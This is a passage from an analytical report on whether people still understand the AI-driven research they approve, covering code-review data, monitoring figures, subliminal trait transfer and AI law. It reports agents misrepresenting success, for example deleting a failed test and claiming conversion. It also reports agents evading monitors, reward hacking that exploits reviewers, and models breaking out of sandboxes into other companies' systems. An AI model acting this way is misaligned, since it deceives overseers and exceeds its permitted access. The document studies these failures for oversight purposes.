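Not every lost skill matters for oversight. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that developers can oversee software without memorising a programming language's syntax, but that they need to know what must always remain true of a system, how it can fail and what its design is meant to achieve. By that standard, developers lost little that they need for oversight when they began using compilers, but they can lose a lot when an agent chooses the training data.

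### Approval that continues without understanding

Lin and colleagues worry that people will keep approving AI's work after they have lost the ability to judge it. The Cognitive Integrity Threshold is their term for the minimum understanding a person needs. Someone above it can test whether an output is right, reconstruct the reasoning behind it without AI, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Someone below it still clicks "approve", which Lin and colleagues call "empty oversight".

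Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse at the threshold instead of declining steadily. They argue that AI makes up for what its users don't know while everything works, but when something unusual happens, users have to work out which assumption failed and can't. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure where the threshold lies. Understanding could also decline gradually and only seem to collapse because nobody tests it until something breaks. In that case, the regular tests without AI that Lin and colleagues recommend would give some warning.

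There is better evidence that people approve things without looking closely. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. They cite experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they would keep prompting an agent, approving its actions and asking for fixes while checking only whether the final result worked.

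Some of them did this on purpose, checking less when little was at stake and more when they planned to rely on the result, which is a sensible way to use limited time. At other times they didn't notice that they had stopped checking properly. An engineer who thinks of the invented borrowers as a small technical detail might make the same mistake for what seems like a good reason.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that careless approval could make later models worse, because developers often train models on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve fluent summaries more readily than careful ones, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training rewards the model for summaries that discourage checking. This is a form of reward hacking in which the model exploits the reviewer. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call the whole loop "potential" and give no example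 of anyone observing it from start to finish.

A common objection is that people will need to understand less as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors. Out of 1,000 changes, 10 errors get through. Suppose a better agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of its changes, and a bored reviewer catches 10% of them. About one error per 1,000 changes gets through, so the software is safer even though the reviewer catches almost nothing.

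This is a strong objection, but if the lab then uses the better agent for 20 times as many changes, about 18 errors get through, more than before. The errors in this example are also accidental, whereas Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent could hide a problem where it predicts its overseer won't look. Lin and colleagues point out that people get less practice at handling failures when failures are rare, so the few that remain may be harder to fix.

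Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations help, but note that explanations can be wrong and that people rarely read every detail. An organisation could instead plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them, which doesn't rely on tired reviewers noticing their own fatigue. Those who miss several errors could take a break or move to another task.

### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

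A model trained on its predecessor's output can pick up the predecessor's faults. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in detail. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase didn't look alarming, but the word became much more common with GPT-5.4.

Staff noticed that the goblins appeared mostly in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, or roughly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Codex helped staff trace the cause to a reward meant to make the personality playful, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The goblin mentions then spread to responses without the Nerdy personality.

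When OpenAI searched the training data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing these words. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Staff noticed the same habit in the new model and had to add an instruction to suppress it.

This is good evidence that a quirk can spread through a lab's own training process without anyone intending it. It also shows that AI can help people find the cause. But OpenAI's staff had an easy clue, because a goblin in an answer about software is hard to miss. A small bias against loan applicants who move often wouldn't stand out in any single answer.

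Some traits may also pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. In research first released in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then tended to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

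Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed subliminal learning but found it uneven. In one test, a Qwen student model named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher told to favour him, compared with about 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. A Ministral model showed almost no effect. In another test, a simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, say standard checks of training data would miss the signal, but they found early signs that the adjustments the data produces during training might reveal it.

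Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) challenged this finding in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA reduces the computation needed to adapt a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments on open models, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions placed before the conversation. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in its training, but in only 13% without them.

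Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, have since transferred more worrying traits. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on number sequences the teacher generated. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of those with men's names. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. But these students were also trained with LoRA, so the experiments don't resolve Nief and colleagues' main objection.

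The teacher and student in these experiments came from the same base model, and transfer between different models seems to be weaker, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). The risk is therefore probably greater for a lab that trains several versions from one base than for a lab that trains each successor from scratch. A model can also inherit behavior without any hidden signal, as when the bank's second network learned to mark down people who moved often because the first network's scores openly did so.

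According to Anthropic's essay, rare faults in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. Nobody has shown this happening. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the students had the trait more weakly than their teachers, so repeated copying alone might make a fault fade. A fault would probably grow only if something favoured it in each generation, as the reward for playful answers favoured the goblins. Careless human approval could also have this effect if Mitchell and colleagues are right about their loop.

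Inherited faults are also expensive to remove. Bodkin and colleagues note that once a flaw in research code or data gets into a trained model, the lab may have to retrain the model.

### Fewer people to object

In a large research team, someone outside a project may hear about a bad idea and object to it. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous systems to a handful of people with few checks on them. They do not claim that labs have already done this.

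A milder version of this separation may have begun. An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's essay described work as an economy of small favours, in which asking a colleague for help with a script also created "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster and leaves no favour to return, but the colleague no longer sees the script. In the third loan case, the agent invented records of frequent movers without asking anyone. An analyst who had to ask the lending team for those records might have met someone who knew that hospitals often transfer their nurses.

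AI could take over some of this role, since an AI reviewer can object to a change at any hour and has no career to risk. But the objection does little if the only person who can act on it also wants the change approved. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees a system should not benefit from approving it. This is harder to arrange as a team shrinks.

### Blame without control

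When the nurse complains, the bank will probably look for a person to hold responsible. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system protects the system by taking the blame when it fails, even if the operator had little control over it.

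The engineer who approved the network shares some of the blame, because they had the authority to reject it. But if the bank gave them only twenty minutes and a summary that obscured the invented borrowers, whoever designed that process had most of the control. The loan officer who signed the refusal letter had even less control than the engineer. Lin and colleagues argue that human review can become a legal fiction that protects an institution by giving it someone to blame.

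Making people accountable can still improve oversight. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. But accountability helps only if people have the time and knowledge to check. Lin and colleagues therefore want responsibility to match each person's ability to verify the work and intervene. If the bank can't give the engineer that ability, they say it should redesign the process, narrow the engineer's role or move the responsibility to someone who can exercise it. For example, the bank could hold the executive who set the twenty-minute limit responsible for whatever the engineer had no time to read.

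## Evidence on how closely people still check the work

The engineer who approved the bank's network is a hypothetical example. Finding out how often real staff approve work they don't understand would require testing what they knew when they approved it, and no frontier lab publishes the results of such a test. The available evidence is less direct and covers how much reviewers comment on code, how often people stop a dangerous command, how much of their agents' output they have time to read, and how much they learn when AI does part of the work.

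### Comments on code in open-source projects

Open-source projects review code in public, so outsiders can count the comments. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and other people can comment on particular lines before somebody merges it into the shared code. Bodkin and colleagues collected the review records of 2,135 AI projects run by 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted only reviews and comments that arrived within eight weeks of submission, so that older changes didn't have more time to collect them.

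The review rate is the share of merged changes that at least one person other than the author formally reviewed. The comment rate is the number of human comments on particular lines per thousand lines changed, among only the changes that a person reviewed. Counting at most 20 comments per reviewer on each change kept a few long arguments from dominating the result.

They then looked for signs that AI had helped write each change, such as the label that Claude Code adds to its work. They also set aside 42 "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter.

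| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traceable AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comment rate compared with early 2024 | 100% | 46% | 36% |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The last two rows come from dividing the paper's monthly totals. Comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Most of the decline in comments per line happened because the average change got longer. In 2026, reviewers left the same number of comments on a change whether or not it showed traces of AI, so the difference in comments per line between those two groups is entirely due to length.

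Without the fleet operators counted, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments a month in June 2026 as in early 2024, but on nearly five times as much code. Some of that growth came from projects that were new to the sample, but the comment rate also fell in the 332 projects that were active throughout. In those projects, it fell to 52% of its early level for changes with no trace of AI and to 36% for changes with some trace of AI.

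The evidence that AI-assisted changes are reviewed less often is weaker. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of changes, the review rate was 78% for both AI-assisted and other changes. A few projects that merge many AI-written changes probably account for most of the gap.

Fleet operators' changes get much less review. People reviewed about half of their merged changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while fleet operators' share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%. In projects active throughout that period, people still reviewed 44% of fleet operators' changes in June 2026, so much of the drop comes from newer projects that may never have reviewed this kind of work closely.

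### Why fewer comments need not mean less understanding

A review with no comments could mean that the reviewer read the change for an hour and found nothing wrong, or that they approved it without opening it. The steady review rate is therefore weak evidence that people still read the code, and the falling comment rate is weak evidence that they have stopped.

Comments might become rarer for several harmless reasons. An AI reviewer may catch typos and simple bugs first, leaving people less to point out. The developer who directed the agent may have read and corrected its code before submitting it, which the public record doesn't show. Some of the extra lines may also need little attention, because the line counts include files that software generated or that developers copied from other projects. A few enormous files of this kind could raise the average length of a change a lot without affecting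 the typical change.

The worrying explanation is that reviewers have a fixed amount of patience. Someone who reads closely for twenty minutes and then skims will find about as many problems in a 700-line change as in a 350-line one, and will miss more in the longer change.

It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed to the decline. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of submitted changes by the second quarter of 2026, but this is a minimum, because some tools leave no trace. The "no trace" group must therefore contain a lot of AI-written code, which may be why the two groups look so similar. By October 2025, when only a few percent of changes had traceable AI use, the comment rate in that group had already fallen to 72% of its early level. The study has no data for the eighteen months between those two points, so it can't show whether the decline began before agents became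 popular.

Data on defects would help show whether the decline in comments reflects careless review. Bodkin and colleagues cite older research in which projects with less participation in code review had more bugs after release. If bugs had become more common in the projects where comments declined most, that would be much better evidence of carelessness. If they hadn't, the missing comments probably mattered little.

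Volunteers review much of the code in open-source projects, while frontier labs can pay people to do it. But the labs' agents write far more code per person, and lab staff work under more pressure to move quickly.

### Approving commands one at a time

Some coding agents ask for permission before they run a command so that people can stop mistakes before they do harm. Anthropic tested how well this works in Claude Code with 1,053 paid testers. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a software company's blog post that relays Anthropic's figures, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%.

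Most commands are harmless and people should approve them, so the 97% isn't alarming by itself. If both figures describe the same requests, people refused dangerous commands four to five times as often as commands in general, so they were paying some attention. They still approved about six in seven dangerous commands.

At that rate, adding a person to the automated check would barely help. If the two made mistakes independently, together they would catch about 90.5% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the check alone.

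Anthropic released the number when it was making automatic approval the default in Claude Code, and a low score for people is a good argument for that change. It therefore had a reason to publish the number, although Unless argues that it had less reason than anyone to publish one so unflattering about its own product. The automated check's 89% also means little without knowing how often it blocks harmless commands, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Even so, people's score of 13.6% is low enough that the main finding would probably hold in a less favourable test.

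People who read only an agent's summary may be misled about what it did. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), Selena Zhang of Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI agents, examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Others falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

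At a rate of two percent, someone who supervises 20 sessions a day would get a seriously misleading report every two or three days, and would find out only by checking the work itself.

### Reading time and testimony inside the labs

Anthropic's own economists (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week.

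Someone with a 40-hour week would therefore need 20 hours to read it all. An employee who set aside four hours would get through a fifth. That might be enough if they chose the right fifth, and Wilmers and colleagues describe staff building tools to help them see what their agents are doing. But the half-week is an estimate of how long it would take to read everything, so it doesn't show how much people actually read.

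Anthropic reported in June that its staff had been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year, including on the most open-ended work. The company interprets this as a sign that Claude's code works. That probably explains most of the decline, since the models have also improved on other tests. But corrections would also fall if people had stopped noticing mistakes, and a lab can't distinguish between the two explanations just by counting corrections.

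Staff have described the change themselves. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code, also wrote that researchers "are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. He thinks researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". In Anthropic's essay, one employee said they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said Claude had produced a day or two's worth of results with "pretty minimal help from me", and that they would have been mildly impressed if a junior colleague had done the same.

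These people know their own habits better than any outside researcher, but they aren't a random sample. Selsam was writing a personal statement about the risks of AI, and Anthropic chose which employees to quote. The remark about the junior colleague also describes someone who looked at the results and judged them. An anonymous survey that asked every researcher how much of last week's merged code they had read would be more useful than a dozen quotations like these.

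### When AI does the checking

Labs increasingly use monitors, often AI models themselves, to watch their agents. Anthropic published figures for its own monitoring in September 2026. Its systems blocked about one agent action in 47,000. They also flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of these reached a person.

An agent that took 1,000 actions a day would be blocked about once every seven weeks. That could mean agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor rarely recognises it.

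The 50 transcripts are similarly ambiguous. Reading them at half an hour each would take 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. If nearly all the flags are false alarms and the software discards them correctly, people may be seeing everything they need to. But if one in a thousand of the other 99,950 transcripts contained a serious problem, people would miss about 100 such transcripts a week.

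A lab could check this by having people read a random sample of what the monitor discarded. If they read 300 transcripts and found nothing serious, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the discarded transcripts had a serious problem. That would still allow for up to 1,000 such transcripts a week. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 transcripts, or 1,500 hours at the same reading speed.

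Anthropic's post also covers how the company divides its computing power, including the share of research compute that goes to safety. This is a poor guide to how well people check the work, because a safety team can use thousands of chips on experiments without anyone reading more of what the agents did.

Automated checks can miss incidents, as one Anthropic investigation shows. After learning that Claude models might have reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had an AI search about 141,000 transcripts, and it found three break-ins to outside companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found that they contained a fourth break-in,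 from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Filtering for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, left 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have done this review themselves, since reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person working full-time more than 75 years. But the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and it was discovered because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

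Anthropic estimates that an AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. All of those bugs had already got past its staff, so people necessarily score zero on that set. A fair comparison would also include the bugs that people caught before release, and count how many of those Claude would have missed. The estimate is a good reason to add an AI reviewer, as Anthropic has done for every proposed change to its code, but not to remove the human one.

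The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### METR's view of Anthropic's safeguards

In August 2026, Anthropic concluded in its risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used the internal version of the report, so they saw more of Anthropic's evidence than the public has.

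Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

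This is an important caveat to Anthropic's monitoring figures. If the company is safe mostly because its models have limited abilities, it will become less safe as they improve, unless its monitoring improves too.

The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's report and didn't inspect the monitoring systems themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions and METR says its conclusions didn't change. Anthropic could easily have suppressed such a critical review, so the fact that it was published makes it more credible.

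### Whether people learn enough to check

People can't check code they don't understand, even with plenty of time. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial to see whether developers learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. The 52 participants all programmed in Python regularly, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The tool was Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time, which none of them had used before.

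Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main concepts.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, although 4.15 is closer to 15% of the total. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical participant without AI did better than roughly three-quarters of those with it. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred.

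The largest gap was on finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Those participants also reported learning more. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

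How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
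| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The two people in the first row delegated the code and still understood it, and it took them less than five extra minutes. That would be very encouraging if it held up, but two people are far too few to rely on. Participants also chose their own approach, and people who ask good questions may learn more with any tool.

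Other experiments give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised people's later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain lasted at least a week. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while people who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. The paper also covers a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

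A study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found a similar pattern. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Some of that difference may have existed beforehand, since people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help. The more useful finding for a manager is that people did worse alone than their performance with AI suggested.

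The experiments give more consistent results on how people use AI than on whether they use it. People who ask for explanations tend to learn more than people who ask for finished work, and automated research mostly involves asking for finished work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, because people can delegate to an agent with less thought.

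None of these trials tested frontier-lab staff, and none lasted long enough to show whether experienced reviewers lose their skills. But experience may protect people less than it seems. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the group without AI did better on average at every level of experience, because the library was new to everyone. Senior engineers are also beginners with an unfamiliar training system that their agents build.

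### What the labs don't publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish how much work their agents do, how often they succeed and how often people intervene. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these figures measures whether staff understand what they approve. The rate of intervention comes closest, but it counts an engineer who reads the code and finds a mistaken assumption the same as one who sees an error message and types "still broken, try again".

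The labs already have logs that could show how often people open the files an agent changed, how long they spend on them and whether they ask about the design. This is only some of the data they would need, because it measures attention, and someone can look at a file for twenty minutes without understanding it.

A lab has to question its staff to measure how well they understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which staff explain their work to outsiders without help from AI. A lab could also write a short quiz like Shen and Tamkin's, which had 14 questions, about changes its engineers approved the week before. It would have to supervise the engineers during the quiz, because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were told not to use AI used it anyway.

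## Laws, company commitments and proposals for keeping people in charge

No law requires an AI lab to check whether its engineers understand the work they approve. Most existing rules apply once a system is in use or on sale, after the research that produced it is over. Labs and outside researchers have suggested ways to cover the earlier stages, but so far these are mostly voluntary.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

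The EU AI Act contains an explicit duty of human oversight. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that judges whether people are creditworthy, so it would cover the bank that refused the nurse a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text. A provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
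- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

When a system that identifies people remotely from physical features finds a match, at least two competent people must normally confirm it before anyone acts on it. According to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers also need the competence, training and authority to do the job.

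These requirements do not bind anyone yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules on July 27, 2026, six days before they were due to apply to loan software. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as lending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

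Article 14 would only partly help the nurse. It would require that a loan officer be able to overrule the network, but the officer could do so without learning that an AI agent had invented 20,000 borrowers to train it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify how much an overseer has to understand. It also covers the period when a system is in use, not the research before it. The Act's separate rules on training data, which are also postponed, would be more likely to expose the invented borrowers because they require providers to examine where the data came from and whether it is biased.

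### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Other parts of the Act have imposed legal duties since 2025 on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Next Web reports that the Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models.

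It is less clear whether the Commission can keep a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says it can't, and that fines are the most it can impose. But Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the dispute may be about what happens if the provider refuses. Scannell adds that a restriction might have little effect if the model remained available online.

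The AI Office is also small. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

### When a model under test enters a real company's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had entered outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents pose a problem for regulators because the harm happened before any release.

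The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. The exemption is meant to protect scientific freedom and innovation, according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the law's drafters probably weren't thinking of a test that was supposed to stay in a sandbox but went beyond it.

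The Commission told MLex that it would decide case by case whether a lab's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the law updated if the exemption does cover such incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that the existing Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

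The Commission has moved slowly. It took its first regulatory step under the Act in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December the Commission was officially still assessing their replies, but it was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

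The same dispute affects automated AI research, even when nothing escapes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act could apply as soon as a lab puts a model to use internally, or once staff in the EU use the model's output. Suppose a lab in California tests a new model for two weeks, then has it write training code for six months and shares the code with colleagues in Dublin. On Apollo's reading, the Act probably exempts the two weeks of testing but not the six months of use.

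The lab might then turn to a second exemption in the Act, which covers AI developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. It could argue that a model built only to do AI research qualifies, which would exempt the kind of system most likely to build its own successor. This argument looks weak for a company that sells models, because the recital treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research. A start-up with no products would have a better case.

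### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally, such as a model getting around human oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, and the state can seek penalties if they don't follow their framework.

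This is useful, but the law lets each lab decide how closely people check the work. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Breaking into a few companies' systems would usually fall well short of that, and the nurse's loan isn't covered.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in March 2026, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Illinois has passed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Bodkin and colleagues cite both among the rules that are leading labs to adopt more safety procedures. They also argue that any such law will miss the risks of automated research if its duties begin at public release, because labs use their strongest models internally first.

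### Promises to stop or slow down

In 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that AI must not be able to replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement isn't binding, and it doesn't define approval, so an engineer who approves an agent's patch to the training code after four seconds has arguably met its terms. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, so a lab that wants to honour the statement must ensure its staff understand what they approve.

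Making the rule more precise can leave dangerous activity outside it. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of runaway self-improvement. For example, a ban on AI changing its own parameters would be easy to check, but it would allow an agent to design, train and release a completely new model.

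Anthropic is willing to pause only under certain conditions. Bodkin and colleagues include its Responsible Scaling Policy among the approaches that call for pauses or extra safeguards once a condition is met, such as a worrying result on a test of dangerous capabilities. This avoids stopping work for no reason, but someone has to decide whether the condition has been met, and a company has a lot to lose by deciding that it has. Even a numerical condition can leave a lot of room for interpretation, as shown by the disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold for accelerated research.

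Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but wants the law to slow the leading labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a similar delay, along with limits on the computing power labs use to make models more capable.

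The wait would slow the feedback loop without stopping it. If a lab produced a much stronger model every 180 days, and each new model did research twice as fast as the last, a 75-day wait would mean using the old model for 75 days and the new one for 105. The lab would get about a fifth less research done than if it had switched immediately.

Whether that is worth it depends on what people do with the 75 days. Outside testers could find a lot in that time, but not necessarily everything, since one of the break-ins by Claude models went unnoticed for about seven months. Deciding what counts as "much stronger" is also a problem, because a lab could release several slightly stronger models instead. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would protect established companies from competition. That is a fair worry about costly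 mandatory assessments, but it applies less to the wait, which would mostly hold back whoever has the strongest model.

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

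Limits like these require a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which underlies its published record of pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Suppose the limit is a pretraining loss of 0.70 and a lab's model is at 0.71. The lab could stop pretraining and put the rest of its computing power into reinforcement learning. The model might become much better at research while its pretraining loss stayed at 0.71.

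Kaplan objects more to the choice of measure than to the idea of limits. A combination of several measures would be harder to game, but labs would have to agree on how to combine them. Anthropic offered to collaborate, so the companies may not disagree very much.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is a member of an outside organisation who gets employee-like access to a lab to assess it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had this kind of access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes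 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

There is some evidence that such access helps, since Anthropic found one of the break-ins only while preparing records for METR. But redactions can remove a lot, as they did from METR's November assessment.

The comparison with bank examiners also has a weakness, since a bank can't send its examiners home, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Bodkin and colleagues note that evaluators have few leading labs to work with, so an evaluator that upsets one could lose much of its work. Anthropic has called for the government to require this kind of access, which would largely solve the problem if labs couldn't choose their own evaluators. Neither company's commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work.

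### Metrics for oversight

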